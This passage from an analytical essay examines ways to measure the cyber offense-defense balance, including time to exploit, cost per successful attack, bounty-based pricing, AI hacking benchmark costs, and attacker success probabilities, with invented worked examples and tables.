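A short observation period can make the average delay from disclosure to exploitation negative even when the full average is positive. Attacks that precede disclosure are usually on record soon after the flaw becomes public, while slow attacks enter the data months or years later. A short period therefore captures the negative delays but misses the large positive ones. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws ten days before disclosure, three flaws ten days after, and three more 400 days after. The average delay across all ten is 119 days.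 Three months after disclosure, however, only seven of the attacks have occurred, and their average delay is −1.4 days.

This does require some of the delays to be negative, and Gerlach is right that truncation can't create negative delays, but late publication in the national database can. If a vendor announces a flaw on Monday, attackers use it on Wednesday and the database publishes it on Friday, the Clock records −2 days for an attack that came after disclosure. The Clock lists this lag among its limitations. It is unclear how many of the Clock's negative values the lag explains, but Jericho's lower count suggests that it could be a lot.

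### Giving every year the same chance

The simplest repair is to follow every flaw for the same length of time. For each yearly cohort, the analyst calculates the share of flaws that attackers used within, say, 90 days of disclosure, leaving out any flaw that is not yet 90 days old. In the invented case above, a one-year window gives a share of 25% for every cohort, so the false trend disappears.

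*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, uses more of the data. A flaw with no attack yet stays in the calculation as one that has "survived" so far. The usual estimate of the share still unexploited after $t$ days is

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of flaws that attackers first use on day $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that researchers are still tracking and that attackers had not used before that day. A flaw published 30 days ago counts toward $n_i$ for those 30 days and then drops out, so it can't bias the estimate for later days. Flaws that attackers used before disclosure need a separate count because the curve starts on the day of disclosure. Neither correction helps if people have become better at noticing attacks.

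We can do a crude version with published numbers by setting the window to zero days. The Clock's table implies that about 153 flaws were exploited by publication day in 2022, 212 in 2023, 298 in 2024 and 261 in 2025. Resilient Cyber puts the total number of flaws published in those years at roughly 25,000, 29,000, 40,000 and 48,000. The share of all new flaws exploited by publication day was therefore between 0.5% and 0.8% every year, with no clear trend, while the Clock's zero-day rate rose from 34% to 54%. The number of such flaws did grow, which is what matters to the people who must respond to them. But a new flaw doesn't seem to have become more likely to be exploited by publication day, at least up to 2025.

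### Hurried attackers or a closing window

If the fall in exploitation times is at least partly real, faster patching may be the cause. Healey and Jain think attackers have to hurry because those who wait six months now find few systems still unpatched. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on the 2023 figures, lends this some support, reporting that Mandiant has evidence of attackers speeding up to beat the expected patching cycle.

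The Clock argues that defenders are running out of time. Thomas Dullien, a researcher and one of the site's signatories, argues that every patch reveals where the flaw was, and that AI will greatly shorten the time needed to turn that information into an attack. If attackers need hours and a company needs weeks to test and install a fix, patching promptly no longer protects it. However, Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were a direct result of AI, so most of the fall in exploitation times up to then probably has other causes.

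Both accounts predict a shorter time to exploit, so the series can't show which is right. The share of vulnerable systems still unpatched when attacks on each flaw became widespread would help distinguish them. If defenders are forcing attackers to hurry, that share should be stable or falling, and attackers should be getting fewer victims from each flaw, whereas the share should be rising if the window for patching is closing. To measure this share, researchers would need patching dates and attack dates for the same flaws over several years.

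The closest comparison of exploitation and patching times is Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2021), with analysis by Cyentia. It combines patching records from nearly 500 organizations with detections of attacks, for flaws published between 2017 and 2020. For each group of flaws, it plots the cumulative percentages of fixes completed and attack activity over time. Defenders are ahead wherever the patching curve is higher.

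Whether attackers or defenders were ahead depended heavily on the software vendor. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that defenders led for all 24 months on Google and Microsoft products, but for only three months on Siemens and WordPress. Organizations fixed half of their Google and Microsoft flaws in about 22 days, and took around 900 days to do the same for Linux and SAP. Exploitation speed varied much less between vendors than patching speed. An average over all software would hide these differences, and could change merely because firms bought different products.

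When someone published exploit code before the patch was out, exploitation came 98 days earlier on average. The previous volume reported a shift of 47 days, but Kenna Security warns against giving much weight to the difference between the two figures, because the shift grows with the length of the period examined.

Comparing the two curves is fairer than comparing two separate averages, but the curves still show percentages of different things. Suppose that after three months firms have fixed 60% of the affected systems and 40% of the eventual attack activity has taken place. The defenders are ahead on the chart, but 40% of the systems are still unpatched and most of the attack activity is still to come.

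### Recent patching figures

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches provides current data on patching. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organizations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

Qualys, a security company, gave Verizon over a billion patching records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes a survival curve based on them, which shows the share of cases still open over time after CISA lists a flaw. Each case is one flaw on one system. After 28 days, 35% of cases were open, up from 27% the year before. Patching was faster in 2023 than in 2022, and faster again in 2024, but then slowed to its 2023 level.

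Abbasi also reports an unchanged median of nine days from detection to closure. This is consistent with Verizon's 43 days if, as it appears, Qualys counts each system separately while Verizon waits until an organization has fixed the flaw everywhere. Defenders worked no more slowly and closed more cases than ever, but the number of cases had grown 7.7-fold in four years, to 527 million. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* says that Verizon's researchers blame the rise in attacks through software flaws more on this failure to keep up than on AI.

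Healey and Jain's reading fits the years up to 2024 fairly well, since patching and exploitation sped up together, but it fits 2025 badly, because patching slowed while exploitation kept getting faster. Better patching can't explain why attackers sped up that year. However, one year isn't much of a trend, and these figures don't measure how many systems attackers reached before the fix.

Mandiant's time to exploit (−7 days) records the first known attack by anyone, anywhere, while Verizon's median time to patch (43 days) describes a typical case among thousands of organizations, so the 50-day difference doesn't show how far behind defenders are. The first attack tends to come earlier when there are more attackers, even if none of them gets faster. If each attacker's delay is random, independent of the others', and averages 100 days, with short delays more common than long ones (an exponential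 distribution), the first of ten attackers arrives after ten days on average, and the first of 20 after five. An organization that patches on day 43 may have been in danger for weeks or may never have been a target.

### What a count of days omits

The first attack usually accounts for a small part of the harm. Kenna Security found that 17% of exploited flaws were used in an attack on the day security companies released a way to detect it, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all the attack activity in the data. Schneier, in *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, quotes a similar finding from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that attackers have the most success with a flaw during the two years after its disclosure. If a spy agency quietly uses one flaw against one embassy a month before disclosure, and a criminal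 group uses another against 10,000 firms three months after disclosure, the delays are −30 and 90 days. The average, 30 days, does not reflect how many victims each flaw had.

Exploitation and patching times also don't measure how serious an attack is. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* compares two flaws from 2023. Attackers quickly exploited one in a payment plugin for online shops, because it was simple and they could automate the attack. They took much longer to exploit the other, a flaw in Fortinet's network equipment that was difficult to use but could get them inside a large organization. Both flaws had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and the slower attack was no less serious for its victims.

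Many break-ins have no disclosure date to count from. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 32% of intrusions began with an exploit, and most of the others began in another way, such as with a deceptive phone call. Flaws in software that a company writes for itself don't enter the public catalogs. Gerlach gives the example of TalkTalk, a British telecoms company. In 2015 intruders used a flaw in three of its own web pages to take the personal details of 156,959 customers. The flaw never got a CVE identifier, so it has no time-to-exploit figure.

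## Cost per successful attack

Cost per successful attack is the total an attacker spends on attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. It can be applied to intrusions like TalkTalk's, which have no disclosure date, and it covers stolen passwords and deceptive phone calls as well as software flaws. It is measured in dollars, which defenders also use in their accounts.

Suppose each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so

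$$\text{expected cost per success}=\frac{c}{p}$$

If each attempt costs $2 and succeeds 4% of the time, a success takes 25 attempts on average and so costs $50. About 36% of attackers would fail 25 times in a row. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a success brings the attacker a gain $G$, the attack is profitable on average when $pG>c$, or $G>c/p$. In this example, a stolen account has to be worth more than $50.

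This measure allows the netting that failed for the invented scorecard. If passkeys cut $p$ from 4% to 1%, the cost per success rises from $50 to $200. If AI then cuts the cost of an attempt from $2 to 50 cents, the cost per success returns to $50, so the two changes cancel out. But doing this with a real scorecard would require knowing how much a rise in adoption changes $p$ and how much a rise in a benchmark score changes $c$ or $p$, and adoption rates and benchmark scores don't contain that information.

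The assumption that attempts are independent is often wrong. Suppose each attempt costs $2 and the method works only on the 4% of accounts with weak passwords. A criminal who will take anybody's account, and tries a new one each time, still pays an average of $50 per success. A spy who wants the finance minister's account will either get it for $2 or never get it this way, so the $50 figure is wrong for that attack.

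The formula also leaves out one-time spending. If an attacker spends $10,000 developing a tool and then $50 per success, ten successes cost $1,050 each and 10,000 successes cost $51 each.

### Measuring the cost with rewards

Attackers don't publish what they spend, so their costs have to be estimated. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already rated ciphers this way, by working out what an adversary would spend on the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. Schechter wanted the same for ordinary software because buyers couldn't tell secure products from insecure ones, so developers had little reason to invest in security.

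The proposal was to use rewards to measure the cost to break a product. Suppose a company offers $5,000 for a working exploit against a rival's product and someone sells it one. A criminal could presumably have bought the exploit for the same price, so the rival's cost to break is at most $5,000. For its own product, the company offers a reward for every flaw reported and fixes each one until the reports stop. If they stop at a reward of $20,000, the cost to break is probably at least $20,000, since anyone able to find another flaw for less would have claimed the money. The company can then show that its product is more secure than its rival's.

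Both bounds depend on how people behave. Many researchers who would sell a flaw to a software company would refuse to sell it to a criminal, or would charge more for the risk, so the true cost to a criminal may be above the estimated maximum. The minimum holds only if capable people know about the reward and look for flaws. Still, the method would suit a scorecard fairly well, because if AI makes flaws cheaper to find, reports should start arriving again at a reward where they had stopped.

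In Schechter's example, a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. Schechter notes in a footnote that this assumes the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. That assumption is usually false for widely used software, because one exploit may work against thousands of customers.

### What success is worth

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio divides the attacker's cost by the defender's and leaves out what either side stands to gain. Slayton (2017) argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that a measure of the balance must include an operation's value to both sides. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017), a policy brief based on that article, defines the balance as the benefit of offense minus its cost, relative to the benefit of defense minus its cost.

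Slayton's case was Stuxnet, the American-Israeli worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (Slayton, 2017) repeats her estimates. The attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran spent only tens of millions on defense. On costs alone, defense had an advantage of about ten to one. But both sides seemed to value Iran's nuclear program at about $10 billion a year, so costs were unlikely to be either side's main concern.

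Suppose Stuxnet cost $300 million and each day it delayed Iran's nuclear program was worth about $27 million to the attackers, or $10 billion a year. It would then have paid for itself with a delay of about 11 days. Slayton puts the actual delay at under three months and calls the operation relatively ineffective. On these assumptions, Stuxnet could still have been well worth the money, even if it cost far more than the defense and achieved little.

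These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and Slayton says she made them largely to show how uncertain such estimates are. Intelligence was the main expense. The attackers needed to know, for example, how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges, and that kind of knowledge generally isn't stored on computers. Even if an AI system had written the exploits for free, much of the cost would have remained.

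Attackers who want money value an attack by their own gain, which can be tiny compared with the victims' loss. Murphy and Stone give the example of WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked up hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded ransoms. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid the attackers only about $250,000. Cost per success can help predict whether such an attack is worth launching, but it doesn't measure the harm the attack would do.

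The same proportional change in cost can also have very different effects. If a theft brings in $100, raising the cost per success from $50 to $200 makes it unprofitable, but raising the cost from $10 to $40, also a fourfold increase, does not. Murphy and Stone worry about falling costs. Many poorly defended firms have escaped attack because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets, but these firms become worth attacking as AI lowers the cost of one more attack. A modest fall in cost could therefore produce a large rise in attacks if many firms are currently just short of being worth attacking.

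Attackers face the risk of punishment as well as expenses. Murphy and Stone count the threat of prison as a deterrent, and they expect AI to make attacks harder to trace. That would make attacks more attractive without reducing what the attacker spends.

### A price index for attacks

Attackers use many methods, so a scorecard needs some way to combine their costs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a method modeled on the consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a basket of typical purchases. Their evolving "basket of cyber goods" is made up of typical attack patterns, and they would measure how much AI lowers the cost of each. They chose seven patterns after analyzing more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident records. The patterns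 include phishing, malware, attacks that flood a service with traffic, and attacks through flaws that defenders don't know about.

An attack has several phases, and AI may help with some much more than others. To estimate how costs divide among the phases, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's security experts what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. The experts estimated the working days that a median Google specialist would need without AI, plus any direct expenses, and the researchers priced the labor at a salary of $500,000. Weaponization, which means preparing the tools for the attack, took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance, or researching the target, took 19%.

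These shares limit how much AI can reduce the cost of an attack by improving a single phase. If weaponization became free and nothing else changed, an attack with the average breakdown would still cost 64% as much as before. To cut its cost by 90%, AI would have to make nearly every phase cheaper.

The shares are probably more reliable than the dollar amounts. A criminal group might pay its hackers a tenth of a Google salary, which would shrink the labor costs without changing their proportions. One case can also dominate a dollar average. The final phase, in which attackers do what they broke in to do, cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 excluding the SolarWinds intrusion.

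Rodriguez and colleagues propose giving each AI model a "cost differential score". In their trial run, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now far behind the best, solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. They report its success rates by skill and a heat map of where it might save attackers money. They don't derive a percentage reduction in the cost of an attack, and it isn't obvious how to do so. A model that solves 30% of malware challenges might save an attacker 30% of the work, or none of it if the other 70% includes a step the attack requires.

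The choice of basket is another difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues selected patterns that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. This is sensible for spotting dangers early, but the index will tend to exaggerate AI's effect on attacks in general, just as a consumer price index would exaggerate price falls if its compilers favored goods they expected to get cheaper.

A fixed basket also ignores attackers' ability to switch methods. Suppose two routes into a company cost 100 and 120 per success, and the index is the average of the two costs.

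| Change (invented data) | Average of the two routes | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|
| AI cuts the second route from 120 to 30 | 110 to 65 (down 41%) | 100 to 30 (down 70%) |
| AI cuts the second route from 120 to 105 | 110 to 102.5 (down 7%) | 100 to 100 (no change) |
| A new defense raises the first route from 100 to 300 | 110 to 210 (up 91%) | 100 to 120 (up 20%) |

When AI cuts the cost of the second route to 30, an attacker who picks the cheapest route saves 70%, but the index falls by only 41%. Economists call this substitution bias. It also makes the index overstate defensive gains. The new defense in the last row nearly doubles the index, but attackers switch to the other route and pay 20% more.

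Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating the basket because they expect attackers to adapt. That helps, but an update based on observed attacks comes only after attackers have switched. A scorecard could instead track the cost of the cheapest route, which is close to Schechter's definition and would reflect a price cut immediately. But real attackers don't know every method. A gang that has always sent phishing emails can't necessarily start breaking into network equipment at the going rate. For most attackers, the right figure probably falls between the two columns.

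### Bounties as prices

Some experiments put dollar figures on both attack and defense. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws in their software. It covers 40 flaws in 25 real systems, with bounties from $10 to $30,485. AI agents got up to three attempts at each of three tasks: detecting a flaw, exploiting a flaw they had been told about, and patching it.

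OpenAI's Codex CLI, running the model o3-high, did best at detection. It succeeded on 12.5% of the detection tasks, worth $3,720 in bounties, and on 90% of the patching tasks, worth $14,152. Model time cost about $123 for detection and $45 for patching, so each dollar spent produced roughly $30 in bounties for detection and $314 for patching.

Both dollar figures measure work that defenders pay for, so the tenfold difference between them doesn't establish an advantage for defense. Detection can also serve attackers, but companies pay for it because it helps them. The attacker's task was exploitation, at which the same agent succeeded 47.5% of the time, but the results give exploitation no dollar value. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the harm from attacks because it is harder to quantify.

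Zhang and colleagues report that agents completed $69,508 worth of patching, but this total adds up the results of eight agents, so a flaw that five of them patched counts five times. The dollar values also depend heavily on which flaws an agent happens to find. Three agents each succeeded at two of 40 detection tasks (5%), but their bounties came to $1,025, $1,350 and $2,400.

*On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) objects to the assumption that a bounty matches a real attacker's gain or the organization's loss. The objection seems right to me about gains and losses, since a project with little money may offer $100 for a flaw in code that banks rely on.

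By Schechter's reasoning, a bounty that somebody accepted for a security flaw is roughly the price at which people will supply such a flaw. It can therefore help estimate what attackers must spend, but it can't be used as a measure of what they earn.

### Dollars per challenge and dollars per point

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on offense and defense in July 2026 and recorded what each run cost. The offensive test had 39 challenges from hacking competitions. In the defensive test, the models searched the records of two staged attacks on a fictional company and answered 31 questions worth 10,300 points. GPT-5.5 did best on offense, solving 94.1% of the challenges at $1.16 per solve. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on defense, with 93.9% of the points at $2.98 per 1,000 points.

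Both prices are in dollars, but they are for different units. The average question was worth about 332 points, so one question's worth of points cost about 99 cents with Opus 4.8. Offense looks cheaper than defense priced per 1,000 points but more expensive than defense priced per question. Neither comparison means much, because answering a question about an old break-in doesn't undo a solved hacking challenge. A fair comparison would need a defensive task that stops the offensive one, such as patching the same flaw before the attacker gets in.

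The published prices also seem to be higher than total spending divided by total successes. Kassianik and colleagues ran each challenge three times, and the spending appears to cover every attempt, but the count of solves includes each challenge at most once. DeepSeek v4 Pro's bill was $64.58 with a cap of 75 cents per attempt, so it must cover at least 86 or so attempts, far more than one per challenge. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 110 of 117 attempts for $42.47, or 39 cents per success, a third of the published figure. The defensive prices appear to be off by the same factor of three, so the comparisons between models still hold.

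The lowest price on offense was 42 cents per solve, for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved only 9.4% of the challenges. It refused 106 of its 117 attempts and succeeded in the other 11. A refusal costs almost nothing, so the refusals hardly raised the average, but nobody could have bought solves for the other challenges at that price. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, the same model solved 87.2%, though other things may also have changed between the runs. Cost per success is therefore misleading without the success rate.

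An average can also hide how expensive the last few successes are. Kassianik and colleagues worked out how DeepSeek v4 Flash would have done with a lower spending cap.

| Cap per attempt | Challenges solved | Total cost | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 29.7 | $30.43 | $1.03 |
| $2.10 | 33.7 | $48.88 | $1.45 |
| Difference | 4.0 | $18.45 | $4.61 |

Per solve, the extra four cost more than four times as much as the earlier ones. An attacker who will accept any target can stop at the cheap ones, but one who needs a particular hard target has to pay the higher price.

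On defense, doubling the same model's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that success in these investigations depends more on choosing the right searches than on spending more. This is less true of GPT-5.5, which gained 2.6 percentage points on offense and 6.9 on defense when the cap rose from 80 cents to $2.10.

### Which costs to count

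Quoting only the price of the successful run, $c$, understates the cost per successful attack by a factor of $1/p$, so the error is largest for the hardest attacks. Suppose an AI system searches a program 500 times at $30 a run and finds a serious flaw once. Finding that flaw cost $15,000. If the other runs found 20 lesser flaws, part of the $15,000 belongs to those, and there is no single correct way to divide it.

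This problem is hard to avoid with human attackers because, as Slayton points out, successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts. Exercises may not help either. Slayton asked an organizer of the National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful breach took, and learned that the organizers didn't collect the data because dividing an intrusion into separate "attempts" would have distracted the people carrying it out. An analyst who knows the total spending and the number of successes doesn't need to count attempts, and AI experiments can log spending and successes automatically.

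A government may not care much about the price of an attack. Slayton warns that a determined adversary may pay a high cost to achieve its aims, and Stuxnet might well have gone ahead at twice the price. But cost still affects how many operations a government can run. A budget of $300 million pays for one attack at $300 million or a hundred at $3 million each. For such attackers, a scorecard could report how many successful attacks a fixed budget buys, without assuming that they stop when an attack becomes unprofitable.

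If the price of using a model drops by 90%, the model cost of each solve drops by 90% too, even though the model is no better at hacking. Attackers really do save that money, so the scorecard should include the saving, but defenders also pay less. An analyst who wants to isolate changes in skill should recalculate every year's results at one year's prices, as economists do when they adjust for inflation. The percentage saving is also smaller once other expenses are included. If an attack needs $2 of model time and $8 of servers and human labor, a 90% cut in model prices lowers the total from $10 to $8.20, a saving of 18%.

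The defender's costs are harder to express per attack. As the CNAS report noted, a defender has to cover everything it owns, while an attacker can pick one spot. Say a firm spends $5 a year to protect each of its 10,000 accounts, or $50,000 in total, and this cuts attackers' success rate from 4% to 1%. If attackers make 10,000 attempts that year, the protection prevents 300 break-ins, at $167 each. If they make only 1,000, it prevents 30, at $1,667 each. The cost per prevented break-in can therefore fall when attackers make more attempts, even if the defense hasn't improved.

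But defenders can share some of their costs. A software company writes a patch once, and it can protect millions of customers. Whether the need to cover everything hurts defenders overall depends on how much of their work they can share this way.

### A ratio that changes with investment

Even when the costs are counted properly, a single ratio often can't describe the balance, because the ratio can change with the level of spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain this problem in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They quote an earlier definition by which a state that must spend $3 million to defeat a defender's $1 million faces a balance of 3 to 1. This implies that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million, which need not be true. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, but doubling the spending might close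 the gap.

Their alternative lets the ratio vary with what the defender spends. Let $A$ be the attacker's investment, $D$ the defender's, and $F(A,D)$ the degree of success that the attacker can expect. For a chosen level of success $S^*$,

$$R_{S^*}(D)=\frac{D}{\min\{A:F(A,D)=S^*\}}$$

The denominator is the minimum the attacker must spend to expect that much success. A high value favors offense, the reverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio. Success can also be measured by degree or probability, which suits cyberattacks better than classifying each outcome as victory or defeat.

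Murphy and Stone cite Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that more investment by both sides tends to help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. In a toy numerical example, a program has ten flaws, both sides spend the same amount, and each side independently finds any given flaw with the same probability. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it.

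| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected number of usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

The attacker and defender spend equal amounts in every row, yet the attacker's chance of having a way in ranges from 9% to 94%. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the attacker's early advantage "gap exploitation" and the defender's later advantage "defensive saturation."

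AI that makes searching cheaper for everyone has much the same effect as both sides investing more, so it could help attackers for a few years and defenders after that. A scorecard that measured the balance only once, at today's level of spending, could be wrong about which side benefits later.

Saturation also requires defenders to keep up, and Murphy and Stone stress that many firms won't. If a defender in the toy example still finds only 10% of the flaws when attackers find 90%, attackers can expect to have about eight usable flaws out of the ten. Real software also changes, and each new feature or supplier's update can add flaws that nobody has looked for yet.

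## Attacker success probability

Attacker success probability is the chance that a stated attacker reaches a stated goal against a stated target, either per attempt or over a period such as a year. It is the $p$ in the cost formula $c/p$. A defender can sometimes estimate it from its own records, without knowing what attackers spend. Rick Howard's definition of winning uses this kind of probability.

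Comparing two success probabilities means something only if both describe the same conditions, and published success rates often describe very different ones.

### What has to be fixed

An attack's probability of success can vary widely with the type of attacker. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt et al., 2023) cites a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which extra login checks stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. The attackers' success rates against the same kind of defense were therefore 0%, 4% and 24%.

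Familiar targets are also easier to attack than new ones. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that removing cases in which AI models had apparently memorized the solution lowered their average success rate on hacking challenges by 29 percentage points.

Measured success rates also depend on the budget. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) tested six leading models on 240 challenges and capped spending at $3 per attempt, counting anything more expensive as a failure. An attacker with $30 might do much better. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance kept rising with the computing budget, with no sign of leveling off.

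A success probability also needs a stated period. Meyer and colleagues' data, discussed below, imply that about 1% of business accounts without a second login check were compromised over five months. At a constant risk, that would be about 2.4% a year.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of an attacker's success rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the best model completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If both models had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least that large would still occur about a quarter of the time.

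### A chain of steps

Most attacks consist of several steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. If $p_i$ is the chance of completing step $i$ once the earlier steps have worked, the chance of completing the whole attack is

$$P=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_k$$

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting into a company's network, then a 50% chance of reaching the customer records, an 80% chance of copying them unnoticed and a 90% chance of selling them. The attack then succeeds 1.8% of the time. If AI makes the sale certain, the figure rises to 2.0%. If AI instead adds the same ten percentage points to the chance of getting in, the figure triples to 5.4%. A tool that helps with a step attackers already find easy can't raise the total much, even if it scores well on a benchmark. Defenders have more choice about which step to target, because halving the chance of any step halves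 the total.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) gives a real example of a hard step. Stealing a bank password doesn't produce money, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them. The thief needs a "money mule", a person who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Each mule can be used for only one or two thefts, so the number of mules thieves can recruit limits their income. Better password theft would therefore add little to that income.

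In a long attack chain, a small improvement in the reliability of each step can greatly raise the overall success rate. AISI's simulated corporate attack has 32 steps. If every step were equally hard, completing the attack 30% of the time would require 96.3% reliability per step, and completing it 60% of the time would require 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the overall rate, so a scorecard that tracked only completed attacks could show a sudden jump even if the underlying skill had improved gradually.

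AISI notes that its simulation does not penalize the attacker for setting off alerts. The attacker also starts inside the network, so a 60% success rate assumes the attacker has already gotten in. If the chance of getting in were only 5%, the chance of completing the whole attack would be 3%, and active defenders would lower it further.

Multiplying average rates from separate studies can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an attacker completes each of two steps 90% of the time against careless firms and 10% of the time against careful ones, and firms are split evenly between the two groups. Each step has an average success rate of 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of completing both. The true figure is 41%, because a firm that fails to stop the first step will probably fail to stop the second.

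### Many attempts at a small chance

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95% | 3 |
| 0.5% | 300 | 78% | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 3,000 | over 99.99% | 15 |
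| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% | 3 |

Halving the success rate per attempt lowers the chance of at least one break-in from 95% to 78%. If the attacker then makes ten times as many attempts, a break-in is nearly certain again, and the defender would have to cut the success rate to a tenth of its original value to bring the chance back to 95%. Once this chance is close to 100%, it barely changes, so the expected number of break-ins is a better indicator for large organizations.

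These figures depend heavily on the attempts being independent. If the attack always works on one firm in 100 and never on the others, like the attack on weak passwords, 300 attempts against a single firm have only a 1% chance of success. If half of all firms are immune and the attack works 2% of the time on the rest, the average is still 1% per attempt, but 300 attempts against one firm have only about a 50% chance of success. For a given average rate, differences between targets always lower the chance that repeated attempts against one of them will succeed.

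Correlation across many targets also changes the spread of outcomes. If 300 firms each have a 1% chance of being vulnerable, the expected number of break-ins is three whether or not their vulnerabilities are correlated. But if they all run the same software, the outcome is likely to be either no break-ins or 300.

AI attackers' failures are at least partly due to luck. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes an experiment that repeated an identical scenario 100 times per agent. Success rates ranged from 25% to 85% across the models. The same attack on the same target sometimes failed and sometimes worked, so trying again was worthwhile.

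Detection makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 2% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out permanently. Even with no other limit on attempts, the attacker eventually succeeds only about 34% of the time. A scorecard that covers only prevention would leave out this benefit to defenders.

### From adoption to protection

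Success probability offers a way to translate adoption shares into something closer to security. In the invented scorecard, the share of accounts with phishing-resistant login rose from 90% to 98%. Suppose an attempt succeeds 10% of the time against an unprotected account and 0.5% of the time against a protected one. If attackers choose accounts at random and a share $a$ has protection, the average success rate is

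$$\bar p=a\times 0.5\%+(1-a)\times 10\%$$

The attacker's success probability roughly halved over two years, from 1.45% to 0.69%, while the number of unprotected accounts fell fivefold. The probability fell less because most break-ins are now on protected accounts. Each additional percentage point of adoption lowers it by 0.095 percentage points, regardless of the starting level.

If attackers can tell which accounts lack protection, their success rate stays at 10%. Suppose that, out of 10 million accounts, the number without protection falls from one million to 200,000. Attackers who make 50,000 attempts a year still have plenty of unprotected accounts to target, so they break into 5,000 a year both before and after the drop. Adoption reduces their successes only when they run short of unprotected accounts.

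Herley argues that finding good targets is much harder than security experts usually assume. In the traditional model, one attacker tries everything against one victim, who must block every possible attack. This model can't describe two billion internet users, because even two million attackers would be outnumbered a thousand to one. It also doesn't explain why people who ignore most security advice aren't hacked every day.

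A profit-seeking attacker has to judge from outward signs, such as an address or occupation, who is likely to be worth attacking. If a fraction $d$ of the population is worth attacking and the attacker needs a fraction $T$ of attacks to succeed, the signs must be roughly $T/d$ times as common among good targets as among bad ones. When one person in 10,000 is a good target and one attack in 20 has to succeed, the signs must be about 500 times as common. Few classifiers are that good; by Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among people with breast cancer as among those without it.

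The same reasoning applies to the invented scorecard. Suppose attackers target only accounts with a visible clue, such as an outdated login page, that appears on 50% of unprotected accounts and 5% of protected ones.

| How attackers choose (invented data) | Success at 90% adoption | Success at 98% adoption |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.45% | 0.69% |
| By a clue ten times as common on unprotected accounts | 5.5% | 2.1% |
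| With perfect knowledge | 10% | 10% |

Higher adoption makes the clue less useful, and may even end the attacks, because more of the accounts that show it are false alarms. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, state that attacks become unprofitable once the chance of a successful defense exceeds $1-c/G$, where $c$ is the cost of an attempt and $G$ is the gain from a successful one. If an attempt costs $2 and a stolen account is worth $50, the threshold is 96%. Attackers who follow the clue fail 94.5% of the time at the start and 97.9% of the time two years later, so by then they would be better off giving up.

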